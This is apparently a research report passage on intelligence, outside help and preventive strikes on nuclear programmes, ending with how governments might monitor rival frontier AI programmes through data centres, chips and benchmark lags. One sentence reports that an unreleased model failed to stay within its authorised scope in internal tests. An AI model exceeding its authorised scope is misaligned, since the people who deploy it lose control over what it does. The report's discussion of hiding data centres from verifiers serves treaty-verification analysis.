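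The same motive can lead a state to make concessions in a dispute with one of the patron's friends. Australia saw Japan as its main threat until 1950, but it accepted Japan's economic recovery in 1951 to show the United States that it shared American priorities.

### Help that the rival cannot measure

A government may know that an outside power is helping its enemy without knowing how much the help strengthens that enemy. Sawyer, Cunningham and Reed (2017), in *The Role of External Support in Civil War Termination*, argue that this uncertainty depends on how flexible the help is. Rebels can spend money on rifles, wages or bribes, or waste it, so a government finds it harder to judge the military effect of money than of most other support.

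Suppose a government and a rebel group dispute a prize worth 100 and would each lose 10 by fighting on. Foreign troops of known quality would give the rebels a 0.35 chance of winning, so the government would offer them 25 and they would accept. Now suppose the rebels receive money instead, which is equally likely to give them a chance of 0.2 or 0.5, and only they know which. An offer of 40 would certainly end the war and leave the government with 60. An offer of 10 would leave it with 90 if the rebels are weak and accept, or 40 if they are strong and fight, an average of 65. The government therefore makes the lower offer and the war goes on half the time, even though the rebels' average chance of winning is the same with money as with troops.

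In their statistical analysis of civil wars, Sawyer and colleagues find that conflicts are less likely to end when rebels receive money and guns from abroad. Other types of support have no such effect or the opposite one. Their theory predicts this pattern, but it may also arise because patrons prefer to send cash and weapons, rather than more visible support, to wars that already look long. The finding also concerns wars in progress, so it is weaker evidence on whether flexible help such as money and guns starts wars.

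Patrons can make their help still harder to trace by sending it through other countries. Karlén and Rauta (2023), in *Dealers and Brokers in Civil Wars*, describe how states support rebels this way, and how the intermediaries may strengthen or restrain the rebels for reasons of their own. A government that wants to know what the rebels will receive then has to judge the intermediary's intentions as well as the patron's.

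Sometimes the rival cannot observe how much help is given. In *Learning it the hard way*, Grillo and Nicolò (2022) study a third country that can send military aid to the victim of an attack without the attacker seeing how much. It can also impose sanctions, which are public. Nobody, including the attacker, knows how strong the attacker's army is. The outcome of a war gives everyone some evidence, and the third country fears what the attacker will do next if it becomes sure of its strength.

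Suppose the attacker's army is equally likely to be strong or weak. Without aid to the defender, a strong army wins with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.5. Aid cuts these chances to 0.8 and 0.2. The attacker's overall chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.5, but it learns more from a victory. It would be 80 per cent sure that its army was strong after beating a defender that it knew had received aid, compared with 64 per cent if there had been no aid.

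Because the attacker cannot see the aid, its confidence after a victory depends on how much aid it thinks the defender had. The third country would therefore like to send more than the attacker expects. The attacker knows this and assumes that the aid was generous, which makes its victory look more impressive. The third country can limit the problem by publicly committing to a maximum amount of aid. Grillo and Nicolò interpret President Biden's statement in March 2022, "We will not fight a war against Russia in Ukraine", as such a commitment. Committing publicly to a minimum can deter the attack, but only if war would harm the attacker enough.

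When deterrence is impossible, the third country's choice depends on whether the defender would fight without aid. If the defender would surrender, the third country prefers to send none, because a war might leave the attacker more confident. If the defender would fight anyway, the third country sends aid and imposes heavier sanctions on the attacker. A threatened government can therefore obtain help by making surrender politically unacceptable at home, for example by encouraging nationalism. But the model doesn't let the two sides negotiate a division of the prize, so it explains the third country's decisions better than it explains why rivals fail to settle.

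### Intelligence as a form of help

An outside power can make a settlement easier by telling the state it supports about a rival's forces. Meirowitz and colleagues add this to their model. Before A makes its offer, there is some probability that a third party's intelligence reveals whether its rival, B, has armed.

In the earlier example, war is 20 per cent likely without outside help. Intelligence that succeeds a quarter of the time cuts that risk to 10 per cent, and intelligence that succeeds half the time eliminates it. B gains nothing from the change, while A's average return rises from 72 to 78 because A can safely make a low offer when it knows that B is unarmed.

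If intelligence succeeds more than half the time, an unarmed B would be found out so often that it does better to arm every time and collect the 28 that an armed state can demand. There is still no war, but A's return falls back to 72. In Meirowitz and colleagues' formulas, B still arms 40 per cent of the time beyond this point, which would not be its best choice.

In this model, B only has to compare the offer with what it expects from fighting, so whether it knows what A has learned makes no difference. Secrecy matters more when the intelligence would also help A to win. Suppose B makes the final offer and believes that A has a 0.6 chance of winning, so it offers A 50. If a patron has secretly given A targeting data that raise its chance to 0.75, A expects 65 from war and refuses. Any split that gave A between 65 and 85 would have suited both. But like Japan in 1904, A cannot explain its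 confidence without losing its advantage, and the patron might also lose its source.

The protégé also has to decide how far to believe its patron. In Davis's model, an intelligence agency exaggerates its country's strength if it values victory more than the country's leader does. A patron's agency could have a similar motive to exaggerate the protégé's strength if the patron would benefit from a rival's defeat without suffering the casualties. A protégé without its own satellites may be unable to check what the patron tells it.

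## What do past weapons programmes show about intelligence, outside help and attack?

Governments have watched, supplied and sometimes bombed one another's nuclear programmes since the Second World War. That record is the best available test of the models, but it is short, and many of the files on why governments attacked or held back are still secret.

### Attacks made and attacks considered

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. British commandos made the first attempt in 1942, against a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway. His survey ends before the 2025 strikes on Iran, and the attacks in it hit the programmes of only four states: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Iraq's programme was attacked in 1980, 1981, 1991, 1993 and 1998. Rivals seriously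 considered attacking at least six other states' programmes before those states had nuclear arsenals: China, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa. Iraq also fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant in 1991, when Israel already had nuclear weapons, but they landed well wide.

Many of the attacks took place during wars that had other causes. Iraq was also bombing other industrial targets when it bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr in the 1980s. Fuhrmann finds only a handful of attacks outside such wars.

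In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) built a dataset of strikes on nuclear programmes that states carried out or seriously considered from 1941 to 2000. They count a strike as seriously considered if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised one that never happened, asked another country to join in, or argued for one in private. They find that states are more likely to attack when they think the other side might use the bomb or become more aggressive once it has one. A history of violent conflict with the target and authoritarian rule there both strengthen this fear. Israel, for example, did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the published analysis and got the same estimate for past conflict, which confirms the calculation but not the coding of the cases.

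The dataset gives little support to the idea that fear of retaliation or condemnation deters attackers, but Fuhrmann's cases suggest that it sometimes does. India dropped its plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly because officials feared an international outcry, and US officials thought the military consequences of striking China and North Korea would be too severe. The dataset and the cases may differ because the dataset treats planning an attack and carrying it out as similar events, so a government that planned a strike but was then deterred would count as evidence of willingness to attack.

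Like Bas and Coe's sample, a list of attacks leaves out states that never started a programme because they feared attack. Suppose ten states want a bomb, fear of attack stops seven from trying, and rivals attack two of the other three. The list would show three programmes and two attacks, and a reader might conclude that threats do not work, although they stopped seven of the ten states. The appendix to *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) partly addresses this by coding states that held back as well as those that got the bomb, but deciding why a state held back still takes judgement.

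### How good were the estimates?

*Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of a study by the political scientists Montgomery and Mount, describes how the United States overestimated the progress of some programmes and underestimated that of others. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that Montgomery sees the missing Iraqi weapons of 2003 as part of a decades-old pattern of exaggeration, which he considers dangerous because it can lead to rash decisions. But there have also been serious underestimates. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, American agencies gave 1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, while the head of the Manhattan Project predicted that it would take 20 years.

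| Observer and target | Judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States on the Soviet Union, 1940s | Bomb most likely in 1953 | First test in 1949 |
| United States on China, August 1964 | Test probably not before 1965 | First test in October 1964 |
| Britain on India, 1965 | Test possible 12–18 months after a decision | Work on a device restarted in 1972, test in May 1974 |
| Britain on India, 1969 | At least six months' warning of a full test, but perhaps not of a demonstration | No warning in 1974 of what India called a peaceful explosion |
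| United States on Iraq, 1991 | Unaware of some nuclear facilities | Those facilities escaped the bombing |
| United States on Iraq, 2002 | Chemical and biological weapons in stock, nuclear programme restarting | No stockpiles and no active nuclear programme |

The British judgements come from *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, which compares how American, British and West German intelligence assessed India and Argentina. The three services did not habitually exaggerate, except when they expected an arms race. More information about a country's intentions did not in itself make their estimates more accurate. This fits poorly with models in which a government can get a more accurate signal by spending more. Looking at how a country treated non-proliferation agreements, including which ones it refused to sign, helped more.

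Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, examined close to 200 American intelligence assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries intended to seek nuclear weapons. Nearly 80 per cent of those he could test were correct. The assessments went from mostly poor to mostly good over time, and he concludes that the agencies learned from their mistakes.

Miller's 80 per cent and the accuracy of the observer's signal in the models measure different things, so the first can't be used for the second. If nine countries in ten were not seeking a bomb, an agency that always answered "no" would be right 90 per cent of the time but would never find a programme. The models need separate figures for how often an agency spots a real programme and how often it clears an innocent state. A judgement about intentions also doesn't show how close a country is to a bomb.

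### Iraq in 2003

Iraq's earlier deceptions made its innocence in 2003 hard to believe. American bombers had missed some of its nuclear sites in 1991, and Iraq had then misled inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. The US government also claimed that Iraq was seeking uranium abroad. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents about a purchase from Niger were not authentic.

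Jelnov and colleagues explain why Saddam Hussein did not cooperate fully even though he had little to hide. Many people in his own ruling circle believed he had weapons of mass destruction. Revealing the truth would have weakened him at home and in the Arab world, and he feared that it might encourage Iran or Israel to attack. He also didn't expect ground troops to reach the heart of Iraq. In their model, some targets would rather be attacked than inspected, but they know how much an attack would harm them. Saddam may have made the same choice only because he expected to survive.

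By mid-February, with 100,000 American troops in Kuwait, Saddam Hussein had become more cooperative. Spaniel cites Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, who recalled that Iraq was no longer denying access and that inspections were going well. Spaniel argues that if uncertainty was the problem, this was the time for Washington to negotiate. Instead, it invaded the next month. Debs and Monteiro reply that Blix's reports remained ambiguous until the war began. They add that if Washington had known that Iraq had no weapons, it might still have attacked because it doubted that it could detect a future programme.

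That second reply makes the case less useful as a test of intelligence accuracy. If Washington really feared what Iraq might do years later, no inspection in March 2003 could have removed that fear. Baliga and Sjöström, Debs and Monteiro, and Jelnov and colleagues also all use Iraq to illustrate their models, so its fit with those models is not independent evidence for them.

### Syria's reactor

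In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al Kibar in Syria before it began operating. North Korea had helped build it. Bas and Coe date foreign monitoring of the programme from 2005, the year the United States discovered the site. They mention reports that Israel was already watching in 2004 but could not confirm them.

Prime Minister Olmert asked President Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush wrote later that the air force could have destroyed it easily, but that bombing a country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel then bombed it alone, and few foreign leaders condemned the attack. The two allies' disagreement about whether to strike makes sense if the reactor threatened Israel more than it threatened the United States. Bush may also have overestimated the political backlash, though the reaction to an American attack could have been worse than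 the reaction to Israel's.

No one negotiated with Syria before the attack. Revealing what Israel knew would have given Syria time to protect the site or seek support. Syria could not use the reactor to deter an attack while keeping it secret. After the attack, Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to stop inspectors from learning more.

Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria fit Bas and Coe's theory less well than they first appear to. Coe's early version treated them as attacks on late-stage programmes. The later appendix assumes that nobody thought either programme was close to success, because neither country had finished a suitable reactor. On that assumption, Israel twice attacked early programmes in peacetime, although the model predicts that observers will usually leave such programmes alone.

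Fuhrmann points out that each programme depended mainly on one facility. Israel could set back the whole effort with a single raid, but might have lost that chance if it had waited and the programme had spread to other sites. The models described earlier do not account for this, because in them an attack works equally well against early and late programmes.

### Libya gives up its programme

The smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold Libya much of its nuclear technology, including a bomb design and centrifuges for enriching uranium. Libyan officials approached Britain about a deal in March 2003. That October, American and British officials had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to an Italian port. In December, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions over the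 next few years.

Talks had already begun before the seizure, but it made it harder for Libya to keep negotiating while hiding its enrichment work. It also showed that the supply network was compromised, so finishing a bomb would have taken longer and cost more. This fits Spaniel's argument that a modest offer can be enough when building is expensive. However, Libya had also been under sanctions for years, and the United States had just invaded Iraq, so we can't tell from this case alone which pressure mattered most.

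The governments that made the 2003 deal with Libya also had a commitment problem, because they could not guarantee how their successors would treat the country once it had disarmed. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and other states considering a similar deal can see what happened.

### China before its first test

The Soviet Union helped China start its nuclear programme in the 1950s by providing training, equipment and plant designs. In 1959 it refused to hand over a prototype bomb it had promised, and in 1960 it withdrew its advisers. China still tested its first bomb in October 1964. Losing this help probably delayed the programme, but nobody can say by how much.

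President Kennedy seriously considered using force to stop China from building nuclear weapons. According to Fuhrmann, the options included attacking its nuclear facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland. In 1963 an American envoy raised the Chinese programme with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed little interest in joint action. By August 1964 American analysts had correctly identified the test site, but they misjudged when China would have enough material for a bomb.

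Better information about the date might not have changed the decision. American officials expected an attack to have serious consequences, and their restraint fits the simple case in the models where attacking would hurt the observer more than the weapon would. Monteiro and Debs argue more broadly that weak states without powerful allies seldom get the bomb because their enemies can attack first, while strong or well-protected states have time to finish. China, for example, was far harder to attack than Iraq or Syria.

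In 1969, during a border crisis, the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking the Chinese nuclear programme it had once supported, even though China already had nuclear weapons. A state that helps design a rival's nuclear plants will also know more than most governments about where to strike them.

### Iran from June 2025

Iran's programme had several foreign sources, including West Germany, which began the Bushehr plant, and China, which supplied research reactors at Isfahan. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, estimated that this was enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* notes that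 American intelligence consistently judged that Iran was not turning the material into a weapon. IAEA inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost every day.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was violating its inspection obligations. Israel began bombing the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck three nuclear sites. President Trump said the programme had been "obliterated", but early intelligence assessments and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, suggested it had been set back by perhaps only months (Davenport, 2025, *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*).

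Whether Israel's attack on Iran was mistaken depends on what one thinks it was meant to stop. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) treats the ability to build a bomb as a spectrum that includes skills as well as technology. Jelnov and colleagues count a state as having the bomb if it could have one within a year or two. By that standard, Iran arguably had the bomb when Israel attacked. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the strikes could count as mistaken if building a weapon means assembling one and American intelligence was right that Iran wasn't doing so.

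Bombing also made the programme harder to observe. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, and inspectors returned to some undamaged sites. But the UN restored sanctions later that month, and in November Iran declared the agreement over.

The IAEA had planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June, the day the bombing started. More than a year later, the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

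The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites came under attack again. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but talks on limiting Iran's nuclear work had still not begun by mid-November. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes an IAEA report of 13 November in which the agency said it could not verify the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. The agency therefore could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it, but it had not found that Iran was building a bomb.

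In June 2026 Grossi said there was a widespread impression that Iran's highly enriched uranium was still near Isfahan, but inspectors have been unable to check. The State Department is offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. War on the Rocks argues that Washington cannot reliably assess the damage or the remaining material without people on the ground, and that Iran may disperse and hide what it has left.

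Iran refuses to discuss a return to normal inspections while the United States threatens further attacks. Iran also accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as cover for military strikes. Chatham House's *Israel’s strikes might accelerate Iran’s race towards nuclear weapons* (2025) predicted that many in Tehran would call for a greater effort to get a bomb. Dumbacher warns in *Nonproliferation Chilling Effect U.S. Strikes on Iran Nuclear Sites Could Cause* that other countries may decide that openness about their nuclear work is now too risky. There is no clear evidence yet for either prediction, partly because inspectors can no longer see what Iran is doing.

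### Does foreign help bring a bomb closer?

Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) finds that states are more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they receive sensitive assistance, meaning help designing a weapon, a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or help building plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) finds that civilian nuclear assistance also makes states more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they face a security threat. Kroenig disputes this and argues that the danger comes from sensitive technology.

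Part of the disagreement is about reactors. Suppliers usually sell them for research or electricity, but they also produce plutonium, which a state can extract from the spent fuel for weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Counting only enrichment and plutonium-extraction plants as sensitive leaves out Canada's contribution, but counting every reactor includes many countries that never tried to build a bomb.

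Both findings could also reflect the recipients' motives, because a state that already wants a bomb has more reason to seek foreign help. And they are mainly about whether states get nuclear weapons, not how quickly. China finished its bomb four years after the Soviet advisers left, while Libya bought equipment for years without producing one. Foreign technology seems to help most when a country has the engineers to use it.

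Foreign help may also make a programme easier to attack. France supplied Iraq's Osiraq reactor, West Germany worked on Bushehr, and North Korea helped to build al Kibar. Attackers hit all three. Large imported plants are hard to hide and slow to replace. But many programmes have had foreign help at some point, so these cases don't show that assistance caused the attacks.

### Which predictions hold up

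The cases support the models' basic claim that the decision to attack depends on what the attacker stands to lose by attacking or by holding back, as well as on its intelligence. Israel and the United States disagreed about whether to attack al Kibar, and the United States did not attack China despite serious concern about its bomb. Libya shows that interrupting supplies can help produce a settlement, though other pressures also contributed. Iraq lacked the weapons its rival feared when it was attacked in 2003, though the reason for that attack is still disputed.

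The cases fit less well with the idea that inspections protect a target from attack. Osiraq was under IAEA safeguards when Israel bombed it, and inspectors were in Iran almost daily before the attacks of June 2025. In Jelnov and colleagues' model, opening sites to inspection proves that the target has no bomb and removes the danger of attack. Real inspectors can measure uranium and count centrifuges, but they can't show what a government will later decide to do with them.

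Iran also shows that an attack can destroy the information an observer needs to decide whether to attack again. The models leave this out because they fix the quality of intelligence in advance. If the first strikes pushed the observer's accuracy below the threshold at which spying deters a programme, they may have made another attack more likely. The second war began eight months after inspectors lost track of the uranium, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the lost information led to it, because the three countries had other reasons to fight.

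We cannot tell from the record where that threshold lies, or whether governments really choose their actions at random. We also cannot use it to test Bas and Coe's claim that better monitoring may sometimes encourage proliferation, because nobody has a reliable measure of how well each observer could see each programme.

Debs and Monteiro's claim that more effective attacks are more often mistaken also can't be tested with so few cases. The clearest attacks since 1980 that began outside an existing war and aimed to stop a weapons programme are those on Iraq in 1981 and 2003, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025. One of the four was mistaken, or two if the attack on Iran is judged a mistake, so the share is either 25 or 50 per cent depending on one disputed case.

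## What can governments find out about each other's frontier AI programmes?

A frontier AI programme needs large buildings, a lot of electricity and tens of thousands of specialised chips, and outsiders can see or count much of this. They can also test the models that companies release. It is much harder to find out what a laboratory has discovered but not published, or what its unreleased models can do. A government can therefore judge the scale of a rival's programme fairly well, but it knows less about its capability and even less about the rival's intentions.

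### Data centres and electricity

Large data centres need huge chillers to keep their chips from overheating, and the chillers are easy to see in satellite images. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the research organisation Epoch AI describes how it combines images with building permits and hardware specifications to estimate a site's capacity. In one case, its researchers had read only that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county and found a large area of newly cleared land, with buildings they recognised as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

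Satellite images don't show what a data centre is for. A site training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it, since AI companies often rent capacity from other firms.

Electricity use is another clue. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that governments could look for unauthorised data centres in grid data obtained by spying. Unlike most commercial buildings, data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. A secret site could also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips draw about 130 MW. The reactors on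 some aircraft carriers can supply that much.

Secrecy about a site is weak evidence of a secret programme. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reports that eighteen American property owners signed contracts to sell land for a data centre without knowing the name of the company buying it. Companies have commercial reasons to hide their plans, so an observer who treated every unexplained building as suspicious would raise many false alarms.

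### How large could a secret data centre be?

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate how hard it is to find sites of different sizes. They measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What might give the site away | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling and power equipment | High, though a well-hidden site could escape |
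| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building | Good, unless the owner hides the site |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Low |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container | Very low |

The 10 MW limit comes mainly from a test of a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. However, recognising a data centre in an image is easier than knowing where to look. Epoch warns that it may miss sites below 100 MW if no news report or database mentions them.

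Counting chips gives a rough upper limit on what a state could hide. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the data centres for only about 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

A site small enough to hide could still train a capable model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released in December 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A site with 10,000 H100 chips could do that in 12 days, if each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages 40 per cent of that. Epoch's more speculative figure for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take the same site about 190 days, or a site ten times larger 19 days.

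A laboratory also needs computing power for experiments, and the largest open sites have far more of it than a secret site would. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, has the computing power of about a million H100 chips. A secret site could therefore probably match last year's models but would need better methods than its rivals to overtake the current ones.

More efficient chips will make it easier to hide a data centre of a given computing power. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, computing power per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would need about 12 MW in five years. But frontier data centres are also growing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest one has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

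A state could also split its training across many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that this would weaken methods for finding large clusters, though whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose the project. Or the state could put the chips under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that this could work for a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. Other governments would have the best chance of catching such a project before it began operating, by watching the few companies that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables.

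Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how long it would take to find a hidden site, but a training run may well finish before the site is found. If an observer has a 5 per cent chance of finding the site each month, it has a 14 per cent chance of finding it during a three-month run and a 46 per cent chance within a year. With a 20 per cent chance each month, these figures rise to 49 and 93 per cent. Building the site usually takes longer than the run, so finding it in time depends largely on whether anyone notices the construction.

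### Chips, papers, people and stolen files

Sales and customs records help show how many chips a country has bought. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the memory they need, which makes world production easier to estimate. A buyer can still hide purchases through front companies, or rent computing power abroad so that the chips never enter its country.

Scientific papers show what a laboratory is willing to share, and a halt in publication is sometimes informative too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission and inferred that the research had become secret. The same inference would be weaker for AI, because companies also stop publishing to keep ideas from competitors. Job advertisements and staff moves can show where a laboratory is expanding, but a government can recruit quietly or use the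 staff of existing companies.

Employees know things satellites cannot see, such as which model a data centre is training and how well it is doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the use of human sources, including spies and whistleblowers, as highly feasible within a year. But an employee may know about only one project, exaggerate its success or be working for the other side.

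Hackers can copy internal test results or the model itself. Shah and Feldman warn that foreign data centres are vulnerable to spying because a hostile state may rent servers there too. Gabbard (2026), the US director of national intelligence, told senators in March that China and Russia were the most persistent cyber threats to the United States and that collecting intelligence was among their aims. A company that expects theft can plant false documents. A working model is harder to fake, although the thieves may not know whether they have taken the company's best one.

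### How far behind is China?

The best open-weight models are Chinese, while the best closed models, which only their developers control, are American. Analysts therefore often use the lag between open and closed models to estimate the gap between the two countries. They test a new open model and check how long ago a closed model reached the same score.

Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on Epoch's general capability index in April 2026. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an average lag of four months since January. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and finds that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

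*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures hacking ability in two ways. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

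CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April and put it about eight months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills.

| Source and date | Test | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
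| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | A different general index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 test | General benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on AISI's short tasks, but in the simulated attack it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that was not at the frontier even then. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, points out that CAISI's result depends heavily on a private benchmark and on an unusual way of scoring another. It adds that CAISI and Epoch both test coding with simple tools instead of the more elaborate software that developers train their models to use.

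Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the lag by almost half. Developers may have trained their models on material similar to the public questions. But outside companies often run the open models in private tests, and if they do so badly, the lag will look longer than it is.

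The estimates differ even on the trend. Epoch found in the spring that the general lag had grown slightly since October 2025, while AISI found that the lag in cyber skills had fallen from the six to ten months it measured for most of 2025. Both could be right, since they measure different abilities. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is about 11 points wide, wider than the average 8-point gap between open and closed models.

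A lag measured in months can understate a large difference in ability. In June, GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind by yaroslavvb's method, but it scored 51 while the best closed model scored 60. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will soon match the large jump in cyber skills that two closed models made in April. According to Aspen Digital, a joint British and American test found that a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, was well below the latest frontier models but above GLM-5.2.

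All these figures compare released models, and the gap between the laboratories' internal models may be much larger or smaller. Suppose the public lag is four months. If American companies hold each model back for six months and Chinese companies release theirs at once, the real lag is ten months. If Chinese companies hold theirs back for four months and American companies release at once, there is no lag.

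American intelligence agencies are less specific in public. Presenting their annual threat assessment, Gabbard called China the most capable competitor in AI and said that it aimed to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030, but she did not estimate the gap in months. She also said that armed forces had used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting. The agencies could have reached their judgement about China's aim without spying, because Beijing published a plan in 2017 to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It is much harder to tell whether a government would use a lead mainly for trade, defence or coercion.

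### What stays inside the laboratories

Companies test new models privately before release and sometimes do not release them. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Outsiders could check the proofs but could not find out what else the model could do.

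In both cases the public learned of the model from a press report or the company's own announcement. A state-run project would have less reason to advertise its results. It could also hold back its best model to look weaker than it was, much as China hid its army in Korea in 1950.

Better training methods may leave no physical trace, because a laboratory can adopt them without changing its buildings, power bills or chip purchases. If it finds a way to train the same model with half the computing power, a rival that counts the laboratory's chips will underestimate what it can do by a factor of two.

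Progress is also hard to follow when AI does part of the research. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. A rival government would struggle to check the August figure, and even an accurate figure would not show how much faster the research was going.

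Faster research could lead an observer to greatly underestimate a laboratory. Suppose a laboratory always releases its models six months after finishing them. If AI doubles the speed of its research, its unreleased work will be ahead of its public models by what used to be a year's progress. An observer who assumed the old pace would underestimate that lead by half a year's progress at the old pace.

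### How this differs from watching a nuclear programme

The IAEA uses satellite images to check what states have declared and to plan inspections, and governments could watch data centres in much the same way. But nuclear inspectors also have a material to measure. Before the attacks of June 2025, they could weigh Iran's enriched uranium and estimate how many bombs it would make.

Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI to highly enriched uranium, because they are essential and only a few companies can make them. Unlike that uranium, chips have millions of ordinary users, and the same chips can serve customers one week and train a secret model the next. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy and move without leaving a building.

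Private ownership makes AI programmes both easier and harder to watch. Companies want customers and investors, so they publish far more than a weapons laboratory would, though they may exaggerate. But they can keep results from their own governments. A leader may then bargain without knowing how strong their own side is. In Davis's model, that ignorance is enough to cause a war.

Even developers learn what a model can do only by testing it, and tests can miss abilities. When a model got stuck in AISI's simulated attack, the testers couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had failed to keep a long plan going. AISI also thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models. A spy who obtained exact copies of a laboratory's test results would face the same uncertainty.

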